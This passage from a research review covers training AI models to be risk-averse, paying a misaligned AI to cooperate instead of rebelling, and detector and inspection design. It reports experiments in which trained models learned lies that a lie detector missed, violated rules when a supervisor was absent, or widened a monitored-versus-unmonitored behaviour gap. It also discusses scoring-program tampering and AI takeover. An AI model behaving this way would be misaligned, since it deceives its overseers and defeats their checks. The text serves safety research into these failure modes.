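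Before training, Qwen3-8B chose to cooperate about 2% of the time at the highest stakes. This doesn't prove that it was risk-neutral, because the target is extreme risk aversion. In one medium-stakes question, the risk-averse answer gives up about $665,000 on average to reduce the chance of losing $70,000 from 22% to 14%. A moderately cautious model would get that question wrong.

| Method | How it works | Cooperation at the highest stakes |
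|---|---|---|
| None | | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitates worked answers | about 70% |
| Tie training | Adds questions where the best options are exactly equal | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | Learns from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Activation steering | Adjusts internal activity while the model runs | 39% |

The learned attitude persisted at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude. Zhang and colleagues replicated the effects with smaller and larger Qwen models and with models from two other families. They conclude that the attitude isn't yet consistent enough to rely on.

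Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to produce the same attitude by describing a personality. They wrote a "constitution" of 8 to 13 first-person statements, including "I am risk-averse, not timid", along with the same utility function. The teacher was a copy of the model with the constitution in its prompt. The student, the same model without the constitution, wrote responses to 960 open-ended situations involving uncertainty, such as personal finance and the allocation of computing time.

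For each token the student wrote, the advantage was

A = ln π_teacher(token) − ln π_student(token)

Training therefore made a token more likely if the teacher assigned it a higher probability than the student did. It used no task reward and involved no actual gambles. The objective was an ordinary average with no risk aversion, so any caution in the student came from the content of the constitution.

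Dhoot and colleagues trained two Qwen and two Gemma models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, on 12 versions of the constitution. They compared the results with supervised fine-tuning, tie training and direct preference optimisation, all of which used questions in the benchmark's format. The character-trained models were not trained on that format but were still competitive on the main money questions, though not consistently better when the stakes were computing time, lives or a user's money.

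The differences were larger when the questions changed form. In four sets of questions, the model had to make its choice inside a longer piece of work, act through a software tool, interpret words such as "likely", or divide a budget freely. The best character-trained students of the two Qwen models chose the risk-averse action 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the other methods. When the budget question had no menu of options, models trained by the other methods often answered in the format they had learned and put everything into the gamble. But on the Gemma models, the other methods did as well as character training or better. The comparison also favours character training, because it uses the best of 12 students against a single run of each other method.

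Identity statements ("I am risk-averse") worked better than procedures ("Whenever a decision touches…") on all four models, and adding worked examples usually worsened the results. The amount of training mattered most. The Gemma models hardly changed over the first two million tokens and then improved sharply, while the Qwen models improved early and levelled off.

The training had side effects. The Gemma-4-31B student became too cautious and refused every favourable gamble in a test of whether models had learned the right degree of risk aversion. All four models also became more likely to choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later. Changes in power-seeking were modest, and scores on a general knowledge test stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original models. Dhoot and colleagues advise against using such training as a safety measure until researchers better understand these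 side effects.

### Paying a risk-averse AI to cooperate

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, gives the reason for wanting risk-averse models. They consider an AI that has acquired goals its developers didn't intend and might try to escape human control. If the AI has nothing to lose, rebellion is its best option even if the rebellion will probably fail. Thornley and MacAskill propose paying the AI to cooperate, so that it would lose the payments if it rebelled and failed.

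A risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would demand more than half the universe. A sufficiently risk-averse AI would accept far less. Let s be its chance of a successful rebellion, h the chance that humans honour their offer, and x the payment. With utility 1 − exp(−a × x), even an unlimited prize is worth no more than 1, so the AI cooperates if

h × [1 − exp(−a × x)] > s

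which gives

x > −(1/a) × ln(1 − s/h)

The table shows the smallest whole-dollar payment if s is 50% and a is 0.01.

| Chance that humans pay | Smallest payment |
|---|---|
| 90% | $82 |
| 60% | $180 |
| 51% | $394 |
| 50.01% | $852 |
| 50% or less | none is enough |

Thornley and MacAskill use the third row as their main example. If the AI discounts future money at 10% a year, $394 is worth about 10 cents a day. An AI with a coefficient 10,000 times smaller would require about $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which could still be affordable for a very capable system.

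Too much risk aversion can make an AI steal rather than cooperate. Suppose it can choose between a 99% chance of stealing $10 and a 51% chance of getting $394 by cooperating. It cooperates if its risk-aversion coefficient is 0.01, but steals if the coefficient is above about 0.07. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark therefore includes questions to detect excessive risk aversion.

On this argument, the finished model's attitude to risk also affects whether audits deter it. A deployed AI that weighs up outcomes it cares about could respond to a random audit like the risk-averse agents in economic models. Thornley and MacAskill argue that audits deter a risk-averse AI from handing in deliberately bad work, whereas a risk-neutral AI would risk being caught for a chance at an enormous prize. This deterrence works through the AI's own choices, so it doesn't depend on how a training update treats the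 spread of rewards.

They also propose combining the two in Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning, where a developer pays the AI real money according to its reward. The payment formula makes the utility of the payment rise linearly with the reward. For example, if utility is 0.9 times a reward between 0 and 1, a reward of 0.5 earns about $60 and a reward of 1 earns about $230. Ordinary training, which maximises the average reward, therefore also maximises the expected utility of a risk-averse AI's payments.

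### Whether the premises hold

The argument requires the AI to be risk-averse about real resources. Thornley and MacAskill reject paying the AI in points, because it might be cautious about points and still want as many paperclips as possible. It would then have reason to rebel, however cautious it was about points. The same reasoning applies to a model trained with a risk-averse objective, since a model can be cautious about the reward signal without being cautious about money or computing power.

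They conjecture that training on real resources would shape the AI's underlying goals. An AI that valued paperclips without limit, understood what money could buy and acted rationally would gamble for more money. Training it not to gamble must therefore change its goals, its beliefs or its rationality, and false beliefs or irrationality would hurt its performance elsewhere. This is plausible but untested. The benchmark in both experiments asks a model to imagine having a bank account, and a model can answer cautiously without having any goals that money would serve. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* notes that researchers disagree about how coherent AI systems' goals are.

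A payment also has to buy something the AI wants. In replies to readers, Thornley says an AI can "bank" many goals, for instance by making some paperclips now. If it cares how many exist in the year 3000, it could launch some into space. He adds that only one part of its goals needs to be bankable. An AI would be harder to pay if all its goals depended on controlling the distant future.

The evidence on high stakes is mixed. Even with the best methods in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, models chose the risky option about 30% of the time. An AI with a 70% chance of cooperating at each of ten independent opportunities would cooperate at all ten less than 3% of the time. An AI that already wanted to take over could also fake caution during training. Thornley and MacAskill reply that risk aversion is simple enough for a model to learn before it becomes capable of such deception. They cite an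 experiment in which 32 training examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles.

Payment won't deter an AI from rebelling if it is more confident of winning than of being paid. Thornley and MacAskill accept this for extremely powerful systems and aim the proposal at earlier ones, which could help with safety research. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter objected that paying these earlier systems would remove the warning that a failed rebellion provides. The reply was that an AI that reveals its misalignment in return for payment also provides a warning, without the damage of a rebellion.

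Making the promise credible may be the hardest condition to meet. Developers control nearly everything an AI sees, and experimenters will probably test it with fake offers, so it has reason to doubt a real one. Thornley and MacAskill suggest public commitments, legal trusts, communication channels reserved for honest offers, and a long record of paying, which small payments make affordable.

Deferred payments are harder to make credible, but developers may need them for work that they can't yet evaluate. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a five-year delay raises the payment from $394 to about $633. If risk-aversion training raised the AI's discount rate to 50%, the payment would be about $3,000. That is still cheap, provided the AI believes that someone will pay it.

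## When the agent can change its chance of being caught

A penalty that is large enough on average may still fail if detection depends on the form of the response, or if inspections follow a pattern the agent can see. In both cases, training can lower the chance of detection without making violations rarer.

### Why an imperfect detector is not a coin flip

Most detectors, like the coding tests described earlier, always give the same response the same verdict. A detector that flags 90% of violations therefore usually catches some violations every time and misses the rest every time, rather than giving each one a 90% chance of being flagged.

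An inspector who makes random errors and catches 70% of violations would catch 91% by looking twice, because the second look catches 70% of what the first one missed. Running a fixed detector twice adds nothing, because it misses the same violations both times. Using several different detectors helps less than one might expect, because their mistakes overlap. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which nine leading language models, acting as judges, were worth only about two independent votes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports a 2024 finding that generating programs until one passes the tests has a limit on accuracy that more computing can't raise, because the tests accept some faulty programs.

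A small calculation shows how this affects training. Suppose a policy starts out violating half the time, a violation gains 1, and a detector checks every response and deducts 12 from those it flags. It always flags the kinds of violation that make up 90% of violations at the start, and never flags the other kinds or compliance. A flagged violation then scores −11, an unflagged one 1, and compliance 0. At each update, a simplified learner multiplies the probability of every response by exp(0.1 × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The last column is for a detector that instead flags any violation with probability 0.9, and uses the average score of −9.8 for every violation.

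| Updates | Violation rate, fixed detector | Share of violations flagged, fixed detector | Violation rate, random detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 4 | 14% | 7% | 2% |
| 23 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 46 | 91% | 0% | 0% |

Under the fixed detector, violations first become rarer because the flagged kinds disappear. The unflagged kinds still score higher than compliance, so the agent gradually shifts to them. The number of flags falls almost to zero with either detector, so a developer who watches only the flags can't tell which outcome has happened.

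The compliance condition therefore has to hold separately for each kind of violation that the policy can produce. If the detector catches kind k with probability TPR_k, the condition is

p × (TPR_k − FPR) × f > g for every k

The overall TPR, and with it the net detection rate J, can be high while one kind fails this test.

The harm from such a gap depends on whether the policy learns to exploit it during training. Egashira and colleagues traced the outcome to how often the policy already produces responses that benefit from the checker's error and how large an advantage those responses have on average. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the loss of accuracy in their experiments followed the product of these two quantities. The review also reports that one checker rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. That result compares different models rather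 than one model during training, but it shows that a detection rate measured on one set of responses may be a poor guide to the rate on another.

### The lie-detector experiment

Cundy and Gleave tested the problem directly by using a lie detector to help label training data for language models. They imagine a developer with cheap labellers, who prefer a lie to the truth unless something alerts them, and expensive experts, who always recognise a lie. The detector reads the model's internal activity and sends suspicious responses to an expert.

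The DolusChat dataset has about 65,000 examples. Each contains background facts, a question from a user, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. An answer counts as deceptive only if the background facts directly contradict it. Most experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and some used related models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

The detector was a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, fitted to 5% of the examples. Its sensitivity was adjustable. In one set of runs, a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of truthful answers caught about 68% of lies, and one that wrongly flagged 1% caught about 91%. Catching more than 99% of lies meant wrongly flagging over 10% of truthful answers.

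The rewards were 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. In the running example's terms, a lie gains 1 and the penalty is 3. Simulated labellers used these rewards to choose between pairs of answers. By the paper's formula, they preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie to the truth 12% of the time. A reward model learned from these choices to score new responses, and GRPO then trained the policy to produce responses with higher scores.

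If detection were random, a lie would earn on average

TPR × (−1) + (1 − TPR) × 2 = 2 − 3 × TPR

The truth earns 1, so lying would earn less on average than telling the truth once the TPR exceeded one third. This threshold follows from Cundy and Gleave's formula, though their paper doesn't state it. The noisy labels move it only slightly. A reward model that couldn't distinguish detected lies from undetected ones would score the truth higher at any TPR above about 0.38, because most of the labels would then favour the truth. If actual random draws had determined the rewards, GRPO's normalisation could have raised the threshold, but to no more than 0.5 in groups of eight.

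The policies trained with GRPO were still overwhelmingly deceptive when the TPR was below about 0.7. (Elsewhere, the paper gives this threshold as 0.6 or 0.75.) With a TPR of 0.57, 93% of one policy's responses were lies, although a lie would have earned only 0.29 on average if detection were random. With a TPR of 0.95, 8% were lies.

The gap between one third and 0.7 arises because the chance of detection depends on the response. With these rewards, a lie has a higher expected reward than an honest answer if its own chance of detection is below one third, whatever the average detection rate over all lies. The trained policies produced lies that the training detector nearly always missed.

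Many of those lies still received higher detector scores than truthful answers, though not high enough to be flagged. A stricter threshold would therefore have caught more of them, but with more false alarms. A developer could use a stricter threshold to check a finished model, but retraining against it could start the same process again.

### Why a more accurate detector helped

Even when the detector's TPR was 0.95, an undetected lie earned 2 and the truth earned 1. The policy with the highest reward was therefore still a deceptive one, but training didn't produce it.

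One reason is that a better detector leaves fewer undetected lies to learn from. With a TPR of 0.9, only about 5,900 of the 58,500 deceptive answers in the training data went undetected. Cundy and Gleave found that one reward model identified about 70% of undetected lies when the TPR was around 0.6, 35% when it was 0.88, and almost none when it was close to 1.

They doubt this is the whole explanation. When the TPR fell from 0.88 to 0.7, the share of undetected lies that the reward model recognised rose only from 35% to 55%, while the policy's rate of lying rose from about 25% to about 90%.

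It does suggest that honesty in these experiments depended partly on the reward model's weakness. The figures in the last two paragraphs come from a version of the reward model that learned from the exact rewards instead of the labellers' choices. This version stood in for a more capable model and generally led to more deception at the same TPR.

### Exploration and drift

The choice of training algorithm mattered as much as the detector. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), an off-policy method, trains the policy on the fixed pairs of answers, with no reward model and no new responses, so the policy gets no feedback on lies it generates itself. Policies trained with DPO lied in less than 25% of responses at realistic detection rates. The lying rate rose gradually as the detector got worse, and was 15% at a TPR of 0.82.

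These figures look less impressive given that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already lied in about 22% of its responses before any of this training, often because the background facts said that someone was forcing it to. DPO mostly kept the policy from getting worse. Cundy and Gleave also note that on-policy methods usually perform better than DPO on other measures, so a developer may give up some quality by avoiding them.

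The other safeguard was a KL penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Training then maximises

R − β × KL(policy, reference)

where KL measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved and β sets the price. A standard result is that the best policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(R/β), then rescales. Since an undetected lie earns 1 more than the truth, its odds against the truth rise by a factor of exp(1/β). With β = 0.5 this factor is about 7, with β = 0.1 it is about 22,000, and with β = 0.05 it is about 485 million. A small β therefore permits lies that the reference model would almost never tell.

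The experiments agree with the direction of this calculation. With a TPR of about 0.7, about 90% of responses were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and the rate of lying fell towards zero as β increased. With a TPR of about 0.9, β mattered much less. Cundy and Gleave attribute the honesty at this higher TPR to the reward model's failure to pick out the few undetected lies. Under DPO, changing β made no significant difference.

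Their recommendations follow from these results:

- Use a detector with a TPR above 90% on the kind of responses that training will produce.
- Prefer off-policy algorithms to ones that encourage exploration.
- Keep the policy close to a reference model that the developer trusts to be honest.
- Keep a separate monitor out of training, to check whether the policy has adapted to the detector.

The last of these is the most general, because it can work even if training finds the best policy. But the separate monitor gives a warning only if it doesn't share the detector's mistakes.

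It is unclear how well these results apply to other models. All the experiments used one dataset, simulated labellers and models that Meta had already trained to be honest, with as few as two training runs per setting. The dataset has no measure of how useful an answer is, so the experiments can't show how much honesty reduces performance. The problem could be easier or harder with larger models. The detector became slightly more accurate as models grew from 1 to 70 billion parameters, but a larger reward model may need fewer examples to recognise undetected lies, and developers of reasoning models often use a very small β. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend across the three model sizes they trained.

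### A detector or random checks

A developer with a limited number of expert labels could use them for random checks instead. The policy then can't lower its chance of being caught by changing the form of its lies, because the expert reads responses chosen at random and recognises every lie in them. Cundy and Gleave compare the two approaches for 120,000 responses, giving random checks as many expert labels as the detector would use, including those needed to build it. They assume that the detector catches 80% of lies and that the policy doesn't adapt to it.

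| Share of responses that are lies | Expert labels | Responses covered by random checks | Average reward for a lie, random checks | Average reward for a lie, detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54,600 | 46% | 0.64 | −0.4 |
| 10% | 40,680 | 34% | 0.98 | −0.4 |
| 10%, cheaper detector | 18,000 | 15% | 1.55 | −0.4 |

The rewards for random checks in this table are recalculated from the paper's formula, because the paper's printed values don't match it. The conclusions stay the same. Telling the truth earns 1, so random checks deter lying in the first two rows, though only just in the second, but not in the third. The detector deters lying in all three rows.

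A detector therefore makes each expert label more useful when lies are rare, as long as the policy doesn't learn which lies the detector misses. The policy can't learn which lies random checks will miss, but with these rewards the checks have to cover more than a third of all responses.

A developer could also combine them, as in the earlier example of a filter for suspicious programs. Suppose experts read everything the detector flags and a random 5% of the rest. Every lie then has at least a 5% chance of detection, whatever its form, and a penalty above 20 makes all lies unprofitable on average. The detector still catches most of the lies, and the random checks catch some of the rest. Cundy and Gleave didn't test such a combination, and a penalty this rare would have the same sampling and normalisation problems as other rare penalties.

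They did test the opposite shortcut, which was to trust the detector's flags without asking an expert. At a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 1%, this would remove the need for 48,600 expert labels. The preliminary results were similar to the main ones at most TPRs, but deception rose again when the TPR was above 0.9. A detector that sensitive also flags many truthful answers, and without an expert to correct them, those answers receive the penalty for lying.

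### Predictable inspection

An inspector who never makes a mistake can still fail if the agent knows when to expect an inspection. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the diesel cars that some manufacturers designed to run cleanly only during emissions tests, and introduces a simple test for the problem, called the absent supervisor.

The agent moves around a small grid, earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step. The shortest path crosses a forbidden tile. In half the episodes, chosen at random, a supervisor is present and deducts 30 if the agent steps on that tile. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there.

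*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses the test and gives the total scores. The short path earns 47 without the supervisor and 17 with it, while the long path always earns 41. The violation therefore gains 6 and the penalty is 30, so an unpredictable inspection would need a probability above 20% to deter it. At 50%, the short path would average 32, which is 9 less than the long path.

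Because the agent can see the supervisor, it can take the long path when the supervisor is present and the short path otherwise. This averages 44, which is better than always taking either path. Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, and both learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent. These algorithms are now old, but any learner that maximises the same rewards would do the same. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies the test to language models.

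In that grid, training rewarded the violation whenever nobody was watching. A developer might try to avoid this by scoring only the episodes that someone is watching, but then an agent that complies only when watched earns the same reward as one that always complies. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found that such training can widen the gap between monitored and unmonitored behaviour in models that they had first given certain traits. The gap mostly did not widen in a control model without those traits.

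Leike and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to penalise the agent in proportion to the mutual information between its actions and the supervisor's presence. Mutual information measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The developer would have to record what the agent does when unsupervised, but wouldn't have to judge it. The second is to inspect at random, so that the agent always has the same reason to behave as if someone were watching. They take this idea from Bentham's panopticon, a prison whose inmates can never tell whether a guard is looking.

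### The design condition

Let o stand for everything the agent can observe before and while it acts, and let p(o) be the probability of inspection given those observations. As in the earlier example of long and short task descriptions, the compliance condition has to hold in each situation separately:

p(o) × f > g for every o

The overall inspection rate is a reliable guide only if inspection is independent of everything the agent can observe.

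A weak hint can be enough to break the scheme. In the running example, suppose the agent can infer from some detail of the prompt whether the chance of inspection is 15% or 5%, and half of its tasks fall into each group. The overall rate is still 10%, but the expected penalties are 1.8 and 0.6, so the best policy violates in the 5% tasks. This works whenever the hint reveals tasks where the probability is below 8.3%, even if the agent can't tell which of them will be inspected.

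A larger penalty lets the designer tolerate some predictability. If the penalty is 24, the required probability falls to 4.2%, and compliance is the better choice in both halves. In general, the penalty has to exceed g divided by the lowest value of p(o). No penalty is large enough if that value is zero, as it was when the supervisor in the grid was absent.

Randomness is neither enough nor strictly necessary to keep an agent from knowing when it will be checked. In the grid, a random draw decided whether the supervisor was present, but this didn't deter the agent, which could see the result. Inspecting exactly every tenth response isn't random, but a model that sees one task at a time, with no record of its position in the sequence, can't predict which responses will be inspected.

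It is safest to choose which responses to inspect after the agent has finished, when the choice can no longer affect what it does. If the choice is made earlier, the agent may be able to detect it. For example, if inspected tasks run on a different computer or with extra logging, an agent that can see these details has the same information as the agent in the grid.

### Training on randomly selected episodes

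Paul Christiano's proposal for "counterfactual oversight" builds this timing into training. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) describes a version for a system that answers questions. The system produces its answer, which stays in isolated storage. A random draw then determines whether this will be a training episode. If so, people work out the correct answer without seeing the system's, and a program scores the system by the distance between the two. The system keeps learning indefinitely, but only from these episodes.

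The system can't predict which episodes will be drawn for training, so those episodes look exactly like the rest. Christiano argues that a system that behaves well in training episodes must therefore behave well in the others. The proposal meets the condition that inspection be independent of what the agent observes. It also removes the ambiguity of training only on monitored episodes, because a policy has no sign of monitoring to base its behaviour on.

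When applied to penalties, the scheme also changes how large they must be. In the running example, an ordinary learner keeps the gain from the nine in ten violations that go uninspected, so the penalty must exceed 10. If it learns only from inspected responses, a violation always scores 1 − f, so any penalty above 1 is enough. The inspection probability then affects how fast the agent learns, but not which behaviour is best. The drawback, as with GRPO groups that the inspector checks in full, is that the agent learns nothing from uninspected responses.

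Choosing episodes to check at random doesn't make the checks more accurate. A fixed detector will miss some violations every time it checks them, and training will still favour those violations. The proposal therefore depends on the checks being thorough as well as unpredictable. Wei Dai's version tries to ensure thoroughness by comparing the output with an independent answer, so there is no judge to mislead. This works for questions with a definite answer that people can find with some effort. It is harder to apply to a long program, because many different versions would be acceptable.

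A commenter, Alex Turner, raised the further objection that the program that computes the score is a physical system, which a capable enough model might tamper with. Christiano replied that gradient descent wouldn't push a model towards tampering. Wei Dai accepted that a problem remains, because a model whose goal is accuracy and one whose goal is a good recorded score behave identically in every training episode where tampering doesn't occur. The random draw can't distinguish them, just as training only on monitored episodes can't distinguish a model that always complies from one that complies only when monitored.

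Rare violations are a more ordinary problem. Christiano's argument concerns how often a system misbehaves, and it gives little assurance against a single serious act. Suppose an opportunity for a harmful violation arises once in 10,000 episodes and the developer checks one episode in ten. On average, the developer will check an episode with such an opportunity once in every 100,000 episodes. Continuous learning can correct the behaviour after that check, but there is a 90% chance that the developer will not check the first episode with an opportunity.

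## When the inspector also learns

A random number generator keeps selecting one response in ten to check, however well the agent behaves. But a person or trained model that loses something with each check and gains only from finding violations has less reason to check as violations become rarer. Once the checks stop, the agent can again gain by violating the rules. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

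### Why neither side settles

Agarwal and colleagues model inspection with a solver, which either complies or violates, and an auditor, which decides whether to run a check that always reveals whether the solver complied. The solver receives r_A if it passes a check or isn't checked, and r_M if a check exposes a violation. It also gains an extra Ω for violating. The auditor earns r_catch for exposing a violation, loses r_fp for checking a compliant response, and loses r_audit for every check.

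Suppose the gap between r_A and r_M is 4, the gain is 1, the catch reward is 3, the false-positive cost is 1 and a check costs 0.5. Setting r_A to zero gives the following payoffs.

| Solver's choice | Auditor checks | Auditor doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Violate | Solver −3, auditor 2.5 | Solver 1, auditor 0 |
| Comply | Solver 0, auditor −1.5 | Solver 0, auditor 0 |

In every cell, one side would do better by changing its choice. If the solver violates and the auditor doesn't check, the auditor gains 2.5 by starting to check. The solver then does better by complying. Once it complies, the auditor loses 1.5 with each check, so it stops checking. The solver then gains 1 by violating again.

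The only stable combination is one where both sides mix their choices at random, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent. The solver is indifferent when the expected penalty equals its gain, which is the boundary of the ordinary compliance condition:

audit rate = Ω / (r_A − r_M) = 1/4 = 25%

The auditor is indifferent when its average earnings from a check are zero:

compliance rate = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp) = 2.5/4 = 62.5%

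The audit rate depends only on the solver's payoffs, and the compliance rate depends only on the auditor's. Doubling the gap to 8 therefore halves auditing to 12.5% and leaves compliance at 62.5%. The heavier penalty would deter every violation if the auditor kept checking a quarter of responses. But a fully compliant solver gives the auditor nothing to catch, so the auditor checks less often until violating and complying give the solver the same expected reward. The expected penalty is 1 both before and after the doubling.

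Agarwal and colleagues note that this old result is known as the paradox of penalties. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) calls the general pattern a "strategic incentive effect", in which each side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour. To raise compliance, a designer has to change the auditor's payoffs. Doubling the auditor's catch reward to 6 raises compliance to 79%, and removing the auditor's false-positive penalty raises it to 83%.

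A catch reward that is too large causes problems if the check makes mistakes. Suppose the check wrongly fails 10% of compliant responses, and the auditor receives the reward for every negative verdict. If the reward exceeds 14, the auditor gains on average from checking even when the solver always complies. The auditor then checks everything, and the compliant solver is still penalised one time in ten. Agarwal and colleagues derive the general condition for this outcome, which they consider undesirable where checks are expensive.

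### Why trained agents may never reach the equilibrium

At the equilibrium neither side can gain by changing its rate, but if the rates drift away, training does not bring them back. If auditing rises slightly above 25%, training raises compliance. Once compliance passes 62.5%, training lowers auditing, and when auditing falls below 25%, compliance starts to drop. The two rates therefore cycle around the equilibrium.

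Suppose both sides use the simplified learner from the fixed-detector example. If they update at the same time, starting near the equilibrium, a full cycle takes about 75 updates and each cycle is about 30% wider than the last. If they take turns, the cycles stay roughly the same size and don't die out.

This agrees with the theoretical work Agarwal and colleagues cite, which found that standard learning rules can cycle in such games and that a mixed equilibrium can't be a stable end point for one common family of rules. They conclude that designers should judge the trained policies by what they do rather than by the equilibrium formula.

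They also see an opportunity in the agents' gradual learning. A designer would most like full compliance with no auditing, but this is never an equilibrium as long as violations bring a gain. Because trained agents take time to exploit a change, though, a designer who keeps adjusting the rewards might hold them near that outcome.

### The solver–auditor experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tried this with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small language model for programming. The solver either wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor read the problem and the program, then either abstained or wrote one test that it predicted the program would fail. Running the program against the real tests showed which model was right.

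The designer's own preferences were a separate set of numbers:

| Outcome | Value to the designer |
|---|---|
| Correct program, not flagged | 1.0 |
| Wrong program, caught | 0.5 |
| Solver abstains | 0.1 |
| Correct program, flagged by mistake | −0.3 |
| Wrong program, not caught | −1.0 |

Neither model trained on these values directly. A controller chose one of eight reward profiles, which differed in how they scored abstentions, catches, misses and false alarms. The solver then trained for 75 GRPO steps and the auditor for another 75. The controller measured the average value to the designer on held-out problems and chose again. It did this 80 times, choosing profiles by Thompson sampling, which favours options with good results so far but keeps trying uncertain ones.

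The main measure was the hallucination rate, the share of all samples in which the solver submitted a wrong program. On 200 held-out problems with eight samples each, the rate fell from 0.619 to 0.286 with the controller. It ended at 0.608 with fixed rewards of 0 and 1, at 0.598 with the default profile kept fixed, and at 0.622 when the solver trained alone for the same number of steps.

The solver achieved much of this by abstaining, but it tended to abstain on problems it was more likely to get wrong. When the experimenters forced it to answer every held-out problem, it failed 86% of those it would have abstained on, compared with 58% of all problems.

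The improvement carried over only partly to LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming-contest problems. The hallucination rate was 0.5675, compared with 0.84 under the fixed 0-and-1 rewards, and the programs the solver submitted were more often correct. But the solver abstained much more often and solved fewer problems overall. It also scored worse than the untrained model by the designer's values. Those values give 0.1 for an abstention and 0.5 for a caught error, so a solver can lose points by declining to write a program whose error the auditor would have caught.

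Each variant had one training run. The confidence intervals cover variation between problems, not between runs, so they don't measure how often the controller would succeed if someone repeated the training.

### What caused the improvement

At first glance, the run with the fixed default profile resembles the inspection game. By the 46th round, the auditor was abstaining 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues explain that correct programs had become so common that the auditor had too little reason to check.

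However, about 60% of the solver's held-out samples were still wrong at the end of that run, so there were many faulty programs left to catch. The default profile deducted 2 points for an invalid test and 0.15 for a test that missed a bug, but nothing for submitting no test on a wrong program. An auditor that often failed to write a working test could therefore score higher by submitting none, even when most programs were faulty. This resembles inaction under penalties more than a shortage of violations.

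It's also unclear how much the controller's choices mattered. It used each of the eight profiles between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their value ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278. It came close to picking profiles at random. No baseline picked profiles at random, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of choosing well from the benefit of varying the rewards.

The average rewards may explain part of the result. Under the default profile, the solver earned 0.1 for abstaining and 0.1 for a wrong program that nobody caught, so when the auditor was silent, guessing never earned less than abstaining. Averaged over the profiles the controller used, abstaining earned about 0.17 and an uncaught error about 0.02, so abstaining earned more on any problem the solver would get right less than about 16% of the time. A fixed profile with these averages might have reduced hallucination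 too, although GRPO normalises rewards, so the averages alone aren't enough to tell.

Other tests suggest that the solver's training accounted for most of the improvement. The experimenters paired solvers and auditors from eight points in training. Averaged over the auditors, the value to the designer rose from 0.049 with the untrained solver to 0.242 with the final one. Averaged over the solvers, it rose from 0.043 with the untrained auditor to 0.197 with the auditor from round 22, then fell to 0.173 with the final one.

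Rewarding a lone solver for abstaining didn't work. In another run without an auditor, the solver received a reward of 1 for a correct program, 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong program. By the end, it abstained on 97.5% of held-out problems and all 400 LiveCodeBench problems. Its hallucination rate fell to 0.010, but it solved only 1.5% of the held-out problems.

The ordinary averages don't predict this collapse, since the untrained solver got far more than one problem in ten right. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably contributed, because it magnifies the 0.1 reward for abstaining in groups where every attempt fails. The training also had no KL penalty to limit how far the solver moved from its starting behaviour.

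### Inspection games with people

People respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 participants in Leipzig play 30 rounds of a theft game. Half of them could steal from one another, gaining 5 points per theft, and the other half could each spend 5 points to inspect one potential thief. An inspector who caught a theft received 10 points. The thief's penalty was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half, with the order reversed between two versions of the experiment.

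The table compares the equilibrium with the middle half of the rates observed across rounds.

| | Penalty of 6 | Penalty of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, equilibrium | 50% | 50% |
| Theft, low penalty first | 54–66% | 33–46% |
| Theft, high penalty first | 64–72% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, equilibrium | 83% | 20% |
| Inspection, low penalty first | 48–56% | 31–40% |
| Inspection, high penalty first | 54–64% | 42–56% |

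The heavier penalty reduced inspection, but by much less than the theory predicts. It also reduced theft, which in theory it shouldn't affect. Inspectors still checked more often than the equilibrium rate for that penalty, so stealing lost money on average and fewer people stole.

Rauhut and Junker then simulated players who remembered how often the other side had stolen or inspected and chose the better response to that average. These players oscillated around the equilibrium, with average rates close to the predicted ones. When Rauhut and Junker added random noise to the decisions, the oscillations quickly shrank and heavier penalties began to reduce theft. A version with about half noise matched the human results best. They therefore argue that punishment deters people because people's strategic reasoning is limited.

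A KL penalty could have a similar effect on trained models. Suppose both the solver and the auditor in the earlier example train with β = 1 and a reference policy that picks each option half the time. Compliance then settles at 68% and auditing at 44%, according to the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Doubling the gap from 4 to 8 again changes both rates, raising compliance to 82% and lowering auditing to 31%. These figures are calculated, and a real language model's reference policy would rarely be so evenly balanced.

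Enforcers may also care about things the game leaves out. In the charity experiment by Friehe and colleagues, enforcers raised the chance of detection alongside sanctions that had been chosen deliberately, but not alongside sanctions a computer had drawn at random. They bore some or all of the cost of detection and earned nothing for catching anyone, so a purely selfish enforcer would always have bought the cheapest option, a 25% chance of detection for 75 points. Friehe and colleagues suggest that a chosen sanction makes punishing an offender seem more worthwhile. An auditor trained only on a reward signal has no such motive unless the designer includes it in the rewards.

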